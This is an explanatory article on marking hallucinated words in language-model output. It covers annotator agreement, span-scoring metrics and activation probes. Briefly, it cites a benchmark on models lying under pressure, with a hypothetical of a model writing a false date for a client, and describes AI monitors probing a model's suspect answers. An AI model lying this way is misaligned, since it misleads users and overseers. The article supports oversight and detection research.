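# Marking the false words in AI output to help human overseers

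## What does it mean to locate a falsehood in a model's output?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes fluent text that is often mostly right but wrong in a few places. Researchers call the wrong parts hallucinations, a term that also covers output that goes beyond the source the model was given. Locating a falsehood means marking the words that are wrong, so that a person or another AI system overseeing the model knows where to look.

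In the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1876", the city is right but the year is wrong, since she was born in 1867. A good mark would cover only the year.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, but names and numbers are often split, so one model may treat "1876" as a single token while another splits it into "18" and "76". For every token, each layer of the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to predict the next token. The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim suggests thinking of the main stream of activations as shared memory that each layer reads from and writes to. A span is a set of consecutive characters or tokens that someone marks as one unit, such as "1876" or "in Warsaw in 1876". An entity is a named person, place, organisation, date, number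 or citation.

### False, unsupported, or a lie

The year 1876 is false because good evidence contradicts it. If the sentence also said that it was raining that morning, a checker would probably find no evidence for or against the rain, so that detail would be unsupported rather than false.

Whether a statement counts as false depends on the evidence it is checked against. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination detectors and the datasets that researchers test them on, sorts statements into supported, contradicted and undetermined, always relative to some body of evidence. Checking a statement against knowledge of the world tests its factuality, and checking it against a document the user supplied tests its faithfulness. A statement can pass one test and fail the other. If a biography misprints 1867 as 1876, a summary that repeats the misprint is faithful to the source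 but factually wrong, and one that gives the correct year is unfaithful.

Undetermined statements are common. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three model families write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and then checked a sample, claim by claim. In a random sample of claims by one model, GPT-5-mini, the evidence supported 68.4%, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% undetermined. A small language model gave the verdicts, so some of the 1.2% are its own mistakes. Still, the undetermined claims outnumber the contradicted ones about 25 to 1, and many of them may well be true. For example, in the article on a learned society's annual meeting, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left the other six undetermined. When the checker could also consult a selection of other websites, it found support for five of those six.

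Many detectors nonetheless learn from labels that merge false claims with unsupported ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a language model with web search label each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information, and counted the last two as hallucinated. One annotated passage, on the court case *Riley v. California*, contains a claim of each kind. It dates a shooting to April 13, 2010, but the sources give August 2, 2009. It also says the defendant had a BlackBerry Curve 8330, but according to the checker's notes, sources mention a phone without specifying the model. The false date and the unsupported phone model have the same red underline. An overseer should read a mark from a detector trained this way as meaning that the claim is either false or could not be confirmed.

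A lie differs from a falsehood because it depends on what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement S that differs from the model's belief B, made with the intent that the receiver accept S as true. Because it is disputed whether models have beliefs in the human sense, the paper uses the answer a model gives consistently when asked neutrally, with no pressure to deceive, as a substitute for its belief. A model that gives Curie's birth year as 1867 when asked plainly, but writes 1876 for a client who needs her to be younger, is lying. If it answers 1876 both times, it is mistaken. A detector of false words should mark 1876 in both cases. By the same definition, a model that took 1876 to be right and wrote 1867 to mislead would be lying with a true sentence, which the detector should leave unmarked.

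The distinction between false statements and lies also matters in practice, because a drop in false statements is poor evidence that models lie less. Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60).

### One wrong year at five levels

A mark covers more or less text depending on its granularity, which is the size of the unit that someone labels, scores or shows. Suppose a short answer begins with the Curie sentence, and its other sentences, about her two Nobel Prizes, are all correct.

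| Level | What carries the mark | Correct content under the same mark |
|---|---|---|
| Token | "76", if the model cuts the year into "18" and "76" | None |
| Entity | "1876" | The century |
| Claim | "Marie Curie was born in 1876" | The century, but not her birthplace, which belongs to the separate claim "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" |
| Sentence | "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1876" | Her birthplace |
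| Answer | The whole answer | Her birthplace and everything about the prizes |

Marking individual tokens is the most exact way to locate a falsehood, but the least natural to read. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where only the final "02" may be wrong. Few readers want half a number highlighted, so a sensible display would highlight the whole year.

Claims are closer to the units people use when they check facts. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) defines a claim as a coherent unit of content that a reader can verify independently, such as "X was born in Y". The Curie sentence contains two claims, but the one about the year skips the words "in Warsaw", so it is not a continuous span. A checker that rewrites an answer as a list of claims must then match each claim to the original words. Obeso and colleagues work with entities partly because entities have clear boundaries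 in the text, and partly because a detector can classify an entity as soon as the model has written it, without waiting for the sentence to end.

The drawback is that many errors lie in the relation between entities. Strictly, this is true even of the Curie sentence, since 1876 is a real year in which many people were born. Annotators mark the year because readers take Curie as the topic and the date as the new information. This convention helps less with "Marie Curie taught Albert Einstein". Both people are real but the teaching never happened, so annotators may reasonably mark the verb, a name or the entire sentence.

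A mark on a single word, such as "1876", also implies that the sentence and the whole answer contain an error. Belikova and Rykov point out that a verdict on the whole answer does not identify the wrong words, so finding them takes a further step. Some faults, however, have no location at any level. An article can contain only true claims and still omit the most important fact, leaving no word to highlight.

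### Why the place of an error is useful

If an answer states a single fact, judging the answer false also locates the error, but most answers are longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates in real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing available. For the standard model, gpt-5-main, 9.6% of claims were incorrect and 11.6% of answers had at least one major incorrect claim, while answers averaged 5.9 correct claims. For the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of answers had at least one major incorrect claim, while answers averaged 7.2 correct claims. These models are more than a year old, and the rates will have changed. But when answers mix correct and incorrect claims, discarding every answer with an error also discards a good deal of correct text.

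Errors are also spread unevenly. According to *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), models are more accurate early in a long answer than later, and earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. *IUQ* (2026) reports that models mix sound and fabricated claims more on a set of biographies than on a set of popular topics, possibly because the biographies are mostly of lesser-known people. A reader could use these findings as a crude rule, checking the second half of an answer and being careful with obscure names. A detector should at least beat that rule to be worth paying for.

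Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which may need several searches to check. Suppose a report contains 40 claims and each takes two minutes to verify. Checking them all would take 80 minutes, while checking only the six that a detector marks would take 12. The shorter check is useful only to the extent that the errors are among those six, because a reader who relies on the marks will skip the other 34 claims.

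An AI monitor, a second model that watches the first, can use the location of a suspected falsehood to choose follow-up questions. A warning that the answer about Curie looks suspicious gives it little to check. If the warning marks "1876", the monitor can ask the first model in a fresh conversation when Curie was born and how old she was when she won her first Nobel Prize, then compare the replies. Inconsistent replies would suggest that the model had guessed. If the replies consistently pointed to 1867, they would raise the more worrying question of why the model wrote 1876.

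### Two families of detector

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a token's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely that token is to be part of a falsehood. Probing takes little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway, and the scores are available while the model is still writing. However, it requires access to the model's internals. Outsiders don't have this access to a closed commercial model, although they can pass its finished text through an open model and probe that one instead. Developers already run classifiers on activations in live products for other purposes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, describes classifiers that monitor two of the company's models in sensitive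 domains and can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

A span tagger works from the finished text and needs no access to the internals of the model that wrote it, so it can be used on any model's output. The tagger is usually a language model itself, which takes the answer as input and returns the spans it classifies as false. Some taggers also compare the answer against evidence, such as a source document or search results, while others use only the text and what they learned in training. A tagger with evidence can catch a wrong year even when the original model had no information that would have shown the error. However, retrieval and extra model calls add cost and delay, and the tagger's labels can be no more reliable than the evidence.

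### How to score the marks

Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, 10 of which are false. A detector marks 16 entities, and 8 of those are false.

Precision is the share of marks that are right, here 8 of 16, or 50%. Recall is the share of errors that the detector marks, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of correct entities that it wrongly marks, here 8 of 90, or about 9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so marking everything does not produce a high F1. Accuracy would be misleading here, since a detector that marked nothing would classify 90 of the 100 entities correctly.

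A false positive rate that sounds low can still produce many wrong marks, because the large majority of entities are usually correct. Obeso and colleagues tested their automatic labeller by planting 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labeller caught 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities left unchanged. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 entities were false, it would mark about 81 of the false ones and 142 of the true ones. Its precision would be 36%, so nearly two-thirds of its marks would lead the reader to check something true.

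All of these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector marks an entity. AUC doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a random false entity scores higher than a random true one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Suppose two false entities score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false entity scores higher in five of the six possible false-true pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC doesn't depend on how rare errors are, so a detector with a good AUC can still have the precision problem just described.

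Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two people each mark 10 of the 100 entities as false, and 6 of their marks coincide. Both leave 86 entities unmarked, so they agree on 92% of the entities. Two people who each marked 10 at random would agree on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

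Kappa measures how much people who read the same answer independently agree about which words are false. When agreement is low, a detector's score against any one person's labels means less than it seems to. Precision, recall, F1 and AUC measure how well a detector reproduces the labels that people or labelling models have settled on. None of these measures shows whether the marks help anyone. Testing that requires an experiment in which some readers see marks and others do not, and which counts the errors each group catches and the true statements each group wrongly rejects. Few of the detectors with published accuracy figures have been tested this way, and most of the experiments used highlights from some other source, so a high AUC in one study and a helpful highlight in another do not show that the detector helps people.

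## Do people agree on which words are false?

People who check the same answer often agree on whether it contains an error, at least when the question is short and factual. They agree less on which words to mark. Many detectors learn from people's marks, so this disagreement affects both what they learn and what their scores mean.

### Why a false sentence may have no unique false words

Two careful annotators could agree about the facts and still mark different words as false. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in 1903 for chemistry" is false because Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. Changing "1903" to "1911" would make the sentence true, and so would changing "chemistry" to "physics". Sometimes the user's question settles which word is wrong. If the user asked when Curie won the chemistry prize, the year is the error. In a biography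 that answers no particular question, either mark is defensible.

The same thing happens in real data. For *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked the unsupported or contradicted words in nearly 18,000 answers that models wrote from supplied material. One source passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for good pictures, and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model told the user to book "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotation covers that whole phrase. An annotator looking for the smallest repair could have marked only the two numbers, or only the word "best", since "good" would have matched the source. As in "Marie Curie taught Albert Einstein", every piece is real, but the model combined them wrongly.

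A word can also be correct when the model writes it and become part of an error later. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in 1903" is true, but becomes false when the model adds "for chemistry". Chatbot models normally compute a token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so a probe that scores each word as the model writes it has little evidence of an error at "1903" and is more likely to mark "chemistry". An annotator, who reads the finished sentence, may well mark the year.

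Even when annotators agree on where an error is, they may disagree about how much text to mark. Dataset builders try to limit this with instructions. Annotators for *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) had to find the smallest spans that would need changing to make a response fit its source. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues collected a model's answers to 4,000 Arabic questions and asked for marks that were "minimal but complete", meaning long enough to identify the error but free of unrelated correct text. One answer names the right chapter of the Qur'an but gives the verse as 29 instead of 77, and the mark covers only "29".

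Only 8.1% of the marks in that dataset are a single word. The median is 6 words and the mean is nearly 10. Where an answer was nonsensical or irrelevant, the annotators marked all of it. According to *Enoki* (2026), a paper on a hallucination detector, annotators frequently mark a phrase that contains the error rather than just the error, so the marks include function words and other text that is not wrong.

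Annotators can disagree about which words are false even when they are given a strict instruction. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) told annotators to mark only the minimum number of characters that would need editing or deleting in answers to questions about images. One answer, in French, says that a black sheep is grazing and describes its lowered head. One annotator marked four separate pieces of the answer, another marked two long stretches, and a third marked all of it. All three agreed that the error was an invention, but the characters marked by both annotators in a pair made up, on average, only 59% of those marked by at least one of them.

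Omissions are even harder to mark, because they leave no word to highlight. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) describes a system that receives a set of arguments on a disputed subject and writes a response from them. Annotators compared each response with the arguments and recorded whether the response as a whole contained a hallucination and whether it left something out. They agreed more about omissions than about hallucinations, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that works with any number of annotators) of 0.73 for omissions and 0.60 for hallucinations. The nearest substitute for marking an omission in the response would be to highlight the neglected argument in the source.

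### Agreement on whether an answer contains an error

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives the best figure for whole answers. Two people independently labelled 300 answers that three small open models gave to questions from standard quiz-style datasets. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88). The conditions were favourable because the annotators could first compare each model's answer with short reference answers, then look things up if those were not enough.

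They also had an explicit criterion. They judged whether each answer was factually correct, not whether it was faithful to the short reference. Valjakka and colleagues warn that automatic labellers may check for faithfulness when they are meant to check for correctness. Suppose the question is when Curie was born, the reference says "1867", and the model answers "in 1867, in Warsaw". The answer is correct but not faithful to the reference, which doesn't mention Warsaw. Without an explicit criterion, two annotators who applied different tests would label this answer differently even if they agreed on the facts.

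Other datasets need conventions that are hard to guess. Niu and colleagues asked models to describe restaurants from structured records in which some fields were blank. When a model treated a blank as "no", they counted that as a hallucination. They also counted details that the source does not mention but that may be true, such as a restaurant accepting credit cards, and gave these an extra label so that users of the data can decide whether to include them.

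Annotators agree less when the material is less clear-cut. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.46 on whole answers. The researchers had picked answers that shared few words with the human-written ones, which raised the proportion of hallucinations to about 35% and probably gave annotators more unfamiliar wording to interpret. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.55 across three tasks, even though the annotators had done a pilot round and received revised guidelines.

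*SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), the report on a competition in hallucination detection, found that annotators often disagreed. Five people judged each output as a whole, and many outputs split the vote, which suggests that hallucinations are not always obvious. Chance explains some of the disagreement, since five votes is a small sample, but the results also varied by task. Annotators seldom agreed unanimously that a paraphrase was hallucinated, but did so much more often for translations and definitions of words. This is plausible because whether a paraphrase goes beyond the original is often a matter of degree.

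Agreement also depends on how a claim is worded. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026), two annotators looked for three kinds of invented quantity in summaries of financial texts and made 200 judgements about each kind. Kappa was 0.88 for amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion"; 0.66 for bare quantities, such as "3.3 billion"; and 0.45 for claims that imply a quantity without stating one, such as "maintained stable debt levels". The annotators judged whole outputs rather than marking words, so these figures exclude any disagreement about where a false span starts and ends.

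Some of the disagreement in that study was about the rules rather than the facts. For bare quantities, the annotators mainly disagreed about whether to count the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" a second time. For implied quantities, they mostly disagreed about summaries that faithfully repeated a source phrase such as "remained stable", apparently because they were unsure whether someone had checked it against the source. Better rules could probably settle many of these cases.

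Errors may be harder to agree on when they depend on several distant pieces of text. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compares a language model's labels with human labels on logs of AI agents carrying out industrial tasks. Agreement (kappa) was at least 0.60 for errors that a reader can recognise from the immediate context, but at most 0.21 for errors of logic and reference, which require comparing different steps. The drop may be partly because the model is worse at labelling these errors, but the paper also argues that two qualified reviewers could legitimately disagree about them.

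### Agreement on where the error is

In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, the experts seem to have agreed almost as well on where the hallucinations were as on whether an answer contained one. Before any disputes went back to the experts, Bekhouche and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated and a character F1 of 0.88 for the marks. Character overlap, the number of characters in both marks divided by the number in at least one, was 0.83.

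Four experts, one for each subject, marked the answers, and these figures come from two research assistants who then reviewed the records, including the boundaries of the marks. A reviewer who sees "29" already marked has little reason to extend the mark to "verse 29", although someone starting from an unmarked text might well have chosen the longer phrase. The figures therefore show that the reviewers found the experts' marks acceptable, but not that they would have drawn the same marks themselves.

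Some evidence suggests that existing marks sway reviewers. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators settled conflicts between human annotators and language models over hallucinations in summaries. When the model had supplied detailed reasons and marked spans, the adjudicators usually sided with it. The model may often have been right, but the paper concludes that seeing the reasons and spans can influence the decision. The adjudicators also disagreed among themselves about what counts as a hallucination.

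Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition, provides a better test because people marked the same answers independently. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a span-labelling task in 14 languages. The published data keep each annotator's marks separate. The English test set has about 11 sets of marks per answer, which is unusually many. When Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator in that set with the majority of the others, the average character overlap was 0.56, against 0.83 in *HalluTruthQA-4K*. The most obvious difference between the two datasets is the marking procedure, but they also differ in language, questions and instructions, so the procedure may not explain the whole gap.

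Mickus and colleagues also had three people mark each answer independently. They compared answers chosen at random from model outputs, outputs that a model had preselected because they seemed to contain errors, and answers that people wrote with a deliberate mistake. Chance-corrected agreement (alpha) on whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.41 for the random outputs, 0.46 for the preselected ones and 0.57 for the human-written ones. With the version of alpha they used, this means two annotators gave the same verdict about 71%, 73% and 79% of the time. For the preselected outputs, the average overlap between two annotators' marks was 0.42, or 0.31 when counting only marks given the same error type.

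People agreed most on the human-written answers because the writers had to include a single type of mistake that a person could discover from the image alone. Models' errors, unlike these, can be vague, repeated or mixed in with correct description. A dataset of planted errors is therefore likely to overstate how well people would agree about errors in ordinary model output, and perhaps also how well a detector would find them.

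In *RAGTruth*, two annotators labelled each answer independently, and Niu and colleagues report that they were consistent on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. Chance agreement inflates both percentages. About 43% of the answers contained a hallucination. If each annotator flagged that share, they would agree on 51% of answers by chance, and 91.8% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.83, close to the figure from Valjakka and colleagues. Converting the span figure in the same way would require knowing how often two annotators would mark the same words by chance.

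Researchers can avoid disputes about boundaries by choosing the spans in advance and asking people only to judge them, much as Obeso and colleagues asked a language model to judge entities. In *SpanUQ* (2026), five annotators saw spans highlighted in the full answer and marked each as correct or incorrect. Across 2,000 spans, their verdicts matched automatic labels 89.4% of the time (kappa 0.62). These figures measure agreement between people and software, not among people.

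### How to score a mark

Researchers who compare a detector with a reference have to decide how much credit to give a partial match. Suppose the reference marks "in 1876" and the detector marks "1876". The set of characters marked in the reference, G, has seven characters, counting the space. The set the detector marks, P, has four, all of which are also in G.

Exact-span F1 counts a mark as correct only if it begins and ends exactly where the reference does, so here it is 0. Character F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over individual characters. Precision is 4/4, because every marked character is in the reference, and recall is 4/7, so character F1 is 8/11, or 0.73. Character overlap, which papers usually call intersection over union or IoU, is |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|, here 4/7, or 0.57. For any one answer, character F1 is at least as high as character overlap, so one paper's F1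 can't be compared directly with another's overlap.

Belikova and Rykov propose a different measure, Span Coverage F1, for cases in which the reference is broader than the error. Its precision is the share of the detector's marks that lie entirely inside a reference mark. Its recall is the share of reference marks that contain at least one of the detector's marks. If the detector marks "1876" and the reference is "in 1876", precision and recall are both 1, and so is the score. The measure deliberately gives no credit for a mark that extends beyond the reference, so if the reference were "1876" and the detector marked "in 1876", the score would be 0.

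| Score | Reference "in 1876", detector marks "1876" | Reference "1876", detector marks "in 1876" | Reference "in 1876", detector marks "6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Character F1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Character overlap | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Other measures use a cut-off. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts a mark as a match if its token overlap with a reference mark is at least 0.5. If one mark is "1876" and the other is "in 1876", and each word is one token, the overlap is exactly 0.5 and the detector gets full credit. DetEval-1D, which Belikova and Rykov adapted from a method for evaluating text detection in images, requires a mark to cover at least 80% of the reference and at least 40% of the mark to lie within the reference. Marking "1876" for "in 1876" fails this test and marking "in 1876" for "1876"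 passes it, the reverse of the result under Span Coverage F1.

Mu-SHROOM uses two scores, which treat disagreement among annotators differently. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a paper by a competing team, explains that the "hard" reference consists of the text that more than half of the annotators marked. The organisers score a detector by how well the characters it marks overlap with that text. The "soft" reference keeps everything that at least one annotator marked. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), by another team, describes how the detector gives probabilities, which are scored by their correlation with probabilities derived from the annotators' marks. A detector can therefore earn credit for giving "1876" a high probability and "in" an intermediate one.

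### How well people score against each other

Belikova and Rykov used the Mu-SHROOM data to measure how people would score as detectors. They took 154 English answers with 1,665 sets of marks. For each answer, they treated each annotator's marks in turn as the prediction and built the reference from everyone else's. They built the reference in two ways. The majority reference contains the characters that more than half of the other annotators marked, and the union contains every character that at least one marked.

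| Score | Against the majority | Against the union |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Character overlap | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

The same human marks score from 0.07 to 0.75, depending on the measure and the reference. Against the union, exact matches almost disappear, because a single annotator who marks a whole sentence makes the reference much longer than what most people marked. Span Coverage F1 rises because an annotator's mark is much more likely to lie inside this longer reference, whereas against the majority, many marks extend past the reference and get no credit.

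Character F1 and character overlap change the least between the two references. When Belikova and Rykov pooled the marks from all the answers instead of averaging the answers' scores, character overlap was 0.455 with one reference and 0.461 with the other. This stability is a good reason to prefer these two measures for comparing detectors, although a detector still scores lower if it marks a shorter phrase than the annotators did.

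Some annotators disagree only about how long the marked text should be. Among 6,280 pairs of differing marks on the same answer, 22.3% had one annotator's marks inside the other's, with the same number of separate pieces. This excludes cases in which one person marked a long phrase and another marked two short pieces of it, so the true share of disagreements about length is probably higher. Many pairs must still differ in other ways, with marks that overlap only partly or cover different words altogether. Span Coverage F1 is low in such cases. It averaged 0.35 where an annotator's marks overlapped only partly with the union of the others' marks, and was 0 where they did not overlap at all.

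### What score a detector can reach

Human agreement of 0.561 is not necessarily a ceiling for detectors. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) reports an average character overlap of 0.531 for a high-ranking entry in the competition. That score averages several languages and uses the official reference, while 0.561 is for English only and leaves one annotator out of each reference. The two figures suggest that a good detector from early 2025 was in the same range as an individual annotator, but they do not support a finer comparison.

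The score of 0.561 is not an upper limit for detectors either. Suppose 11 people check an answer, and six mark "in 1876" while five mark "1876". The official reference is "in 1876" because more than half marked "in", so a detector that marks "in 1876" has an overlap of 1. Belikova and Rykov scored each person against a reference made from the other people's marks. If we leave out one of the six, the others split five to five, "in" has no majority, and the reference becomes "1876". If we leave out one of the five, the reference is still "in 1876". The person left out has marked the other version in both cases, so all 11 people score 0.57. A detector can do better than every one of them by learning which version the majority usually prefers.

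In this example, a single annotator could also have changed the official reference. If one of the six had marked "1876" instead, the detector's overlap would fall from 1 to 0.57 and its exact-span F1 from 1 to 0, even though its output was the same. Over many answers these effects partly cancel out, but a small difference between two detectors may still reflect how well each one matches the annotators' habits. A detector that learned to mark whole phrases will also lose points on a dataset whose annotators marked single words, even if it finds every error.

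Some low scores reflect mistakes in the reference rather than arguable choices about where a mark should start or end. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) attributes 64% of the reference marks that one detector missed entirely to human labelling error. A high score, such as an overlap above 0.8, is easier to reach if one person made all the marks in a subject, or if reviewers only corrected marks they had been shown, because the reference then follows a more consistent style.

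Span Coverage F1 removes the penalty for short marks, but it can be gamed. Belikova and Rykov tested this by marking one character inside each reference mark. This covered an average of 3.1% of the characters in the reference, so character overlap was only 0.031, but Span Coverage F1 was a perfect 1. The trick requires finding the errors, so a high score does mean that the detector pointed to the right places, but the marks could still be close to useless for a reader if they highlight only one letter of each error. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with character F1 or character overlap.

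How strictly a measure should treat the boundaries of a mark depends on how the marks will be used. If a person will check each one against a source, "1876" and "in 1876" are equally useful, and a measure that scores them very differently is a poor guide to the detector's value. If software will delete or rewrite the marked text automatically, the exact boundaries matter, since deleting only "1876" from "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1876" would leave a stray "in" at the end.

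## How does a probe score each token for falsehood?

A probe that marks the false year "1876" in an answer about Marie Curie has to give the year a high score and the words around it low scores. Researchers have more often trained probes to classify a whole answer as correct or incorrect, because those labels are easy to produce by comparing the answer with a known correct one. A whole-answer probe can still score every token, since its formula works on any token's activations, but the high scores tend to be spread over the text.

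### Why whole-answer probes give diffuse scores

A probe has to combine many tokens to reach one verdict, a step researchers call pooling. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how McKenzie and colleagues compared pooling methods for probes that detect high-stakes conversations. The methods included the mean over all tokens, the highest score, the last token alone, and two kinds of weighted average, called softmax and attention. The mean and the two weighted averages worked best. The comparison was of verdicts on whole texts, and a pooling method that gives good verdicts can still be of little use for finding the error.

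A linear probe that averages the activations of all tokens and then applies its weights gets the same result as one that computes a total for each token and then averages the totals. Suppose an answer has four tokens. If their totals are 0, 0, 0 and 8, the average is 2, which converts to a score of 0.88. Totals of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give the same average and score. Training compares only the final score with the label, so it does not favour the pattern that picks out one token. A probe trained on the last token alone is even less constrained, because its training never involves the scores of earlier tokens.

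In a small 2025 experiment, Heimersheim tested whether labels on individual tokens would give sharper scores. The aim was to help a second model question the first about a suspicious passage, which is difficult if scores fluctuate throughout the text or are high everywhere. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote about 500 questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one. One correct answer was "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is Paris", and the wrong version ended in "London". For some of the wrong answers, a smaller version of Claude then marked the tokens that made them false. Heimersheim removed the cases where it skipped tokens or marked none, which left about 100 labelled answers.

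The probe was a logistic regression, the simplest kind of probe described earlier. It read activations from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, and was trained to output 1 for the marked tokens and 0 for all others. Heimersheim also trained three probes on whole-answer labels. One used the mean of the activations, one the last token, and one every token, with each token given the label of its answer.

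On answers kept out of training, the probe with token labels mostly gave high scores only to the wrong words. The mean and last-token probes gave diluted scores across the sentence. The mean probe's highest-scoring token was the same in the correct and wrong versions, so looking only at that token did not help. The probe trained with one label for every token in an answer did badly, as expected, because identical activations received opposite labels. For example, "Located on the Seine River" has the same activations in both versions because it comes before "Paris" or "London", but it is labelled "correct" in one and "wrong" in the other.

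The probe with token labels also classified whole statements better than the mean probe, although the two had different training and test examples. But it missed the errors in examples about Warsaw and Sofia, sometimes fired on harmless numbers, and struggled with names that take up several tokens, which the labeller had marked inconsistently. It worked only partly on statements that were not in question-and-answer form. Heimersheim used the test answers to choose one of the training settings, which slightly inflates the results. Because Claude had written the sentences, the probe could not learn any signal that appears only when Qwen produces an error of its own.

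### Where in an answer the signal is strongest

Earlier work suggested that some tokens are much more informative than others. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four small open models answer questions from ten datasets, with no set answer length. They then trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position to predict whether the answer was correct. The most useful positions were the "exact answer tokens", the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The researchers used another language model to find these tokens.

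For Mistral-7B-Instruct on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the AUC was 0.71 at the last token of the answer and 0.85 at the exact answer. On a set of maths questions, it rose from 0.74 to 0.92. The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, from 0.81 to 0.83.

The signal was also strong immediately after the question, before the model had written a word. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the AUC at that point was 0.76, higher than at the end of the answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that these activations encode the model's general ability to answer the question. If so, a probe can predict errors fairly well from the question's difficulty, without any information about which word is wrong.

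Their probes are not yet token-level detectors. Each one learned to judge answers from a single position, so it was not trained to give low scores elsewhere. Someone also has to find the exact answer before applying the probe, and a biography with 40 claims has no single exact answer.

A detector can instead learn which tokens to use. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) describes a method that needs only one label for each whole answer. It assumes that an incorrect answer contains at least one bad token and a correct answer contains none. The method trains the token selection and the detector together, using the most representative tokens from incorrect answers and, as counterexamples, the most suspicious-looking tokens from correct ones. A whole-answer label provides much weaker supervision for a long text than for a short one, because knowing that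 there is an error somewhere in 600 words reveals little about any particular word.

### Labelling long answers

Obeso and colleagues chose the more expensive method of labelling the entities inside long answers. They started from LongFact, a published set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and made a set ten times larger called LongFact++. It includes questions on narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and requests for biographies, research overviews with references, and accounts of landmark US court cases. They used only well-known cases because models often refused to discuss obscure ones, and a refusal contains hardly anything to label.

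Each request also asked for as many specific names, numbers, places and dates as possible. The resulting answers are dense in entities and probably contain more errors than ordinary answers. This is convenient for training, but a detector's precision would be lower in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

Five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, wrote the answers. For the two main ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the probes trained on about 25,000 labelled samples from all five models. Most samples were long answers, and the rest were short answers to trivia questions.

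Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled the entities in the long answers, copying out each one and briefly explaining its verdict. Its instructions required an entity to be correct in context as well as real, so 1876 would fail as the year of Curie's birth. The copied text had to match the answer word for word, which let software find the corresponding tokens. This requirement also removed some of the labeller's own hallucinations, such as objections to a figure the answer never mentioned.

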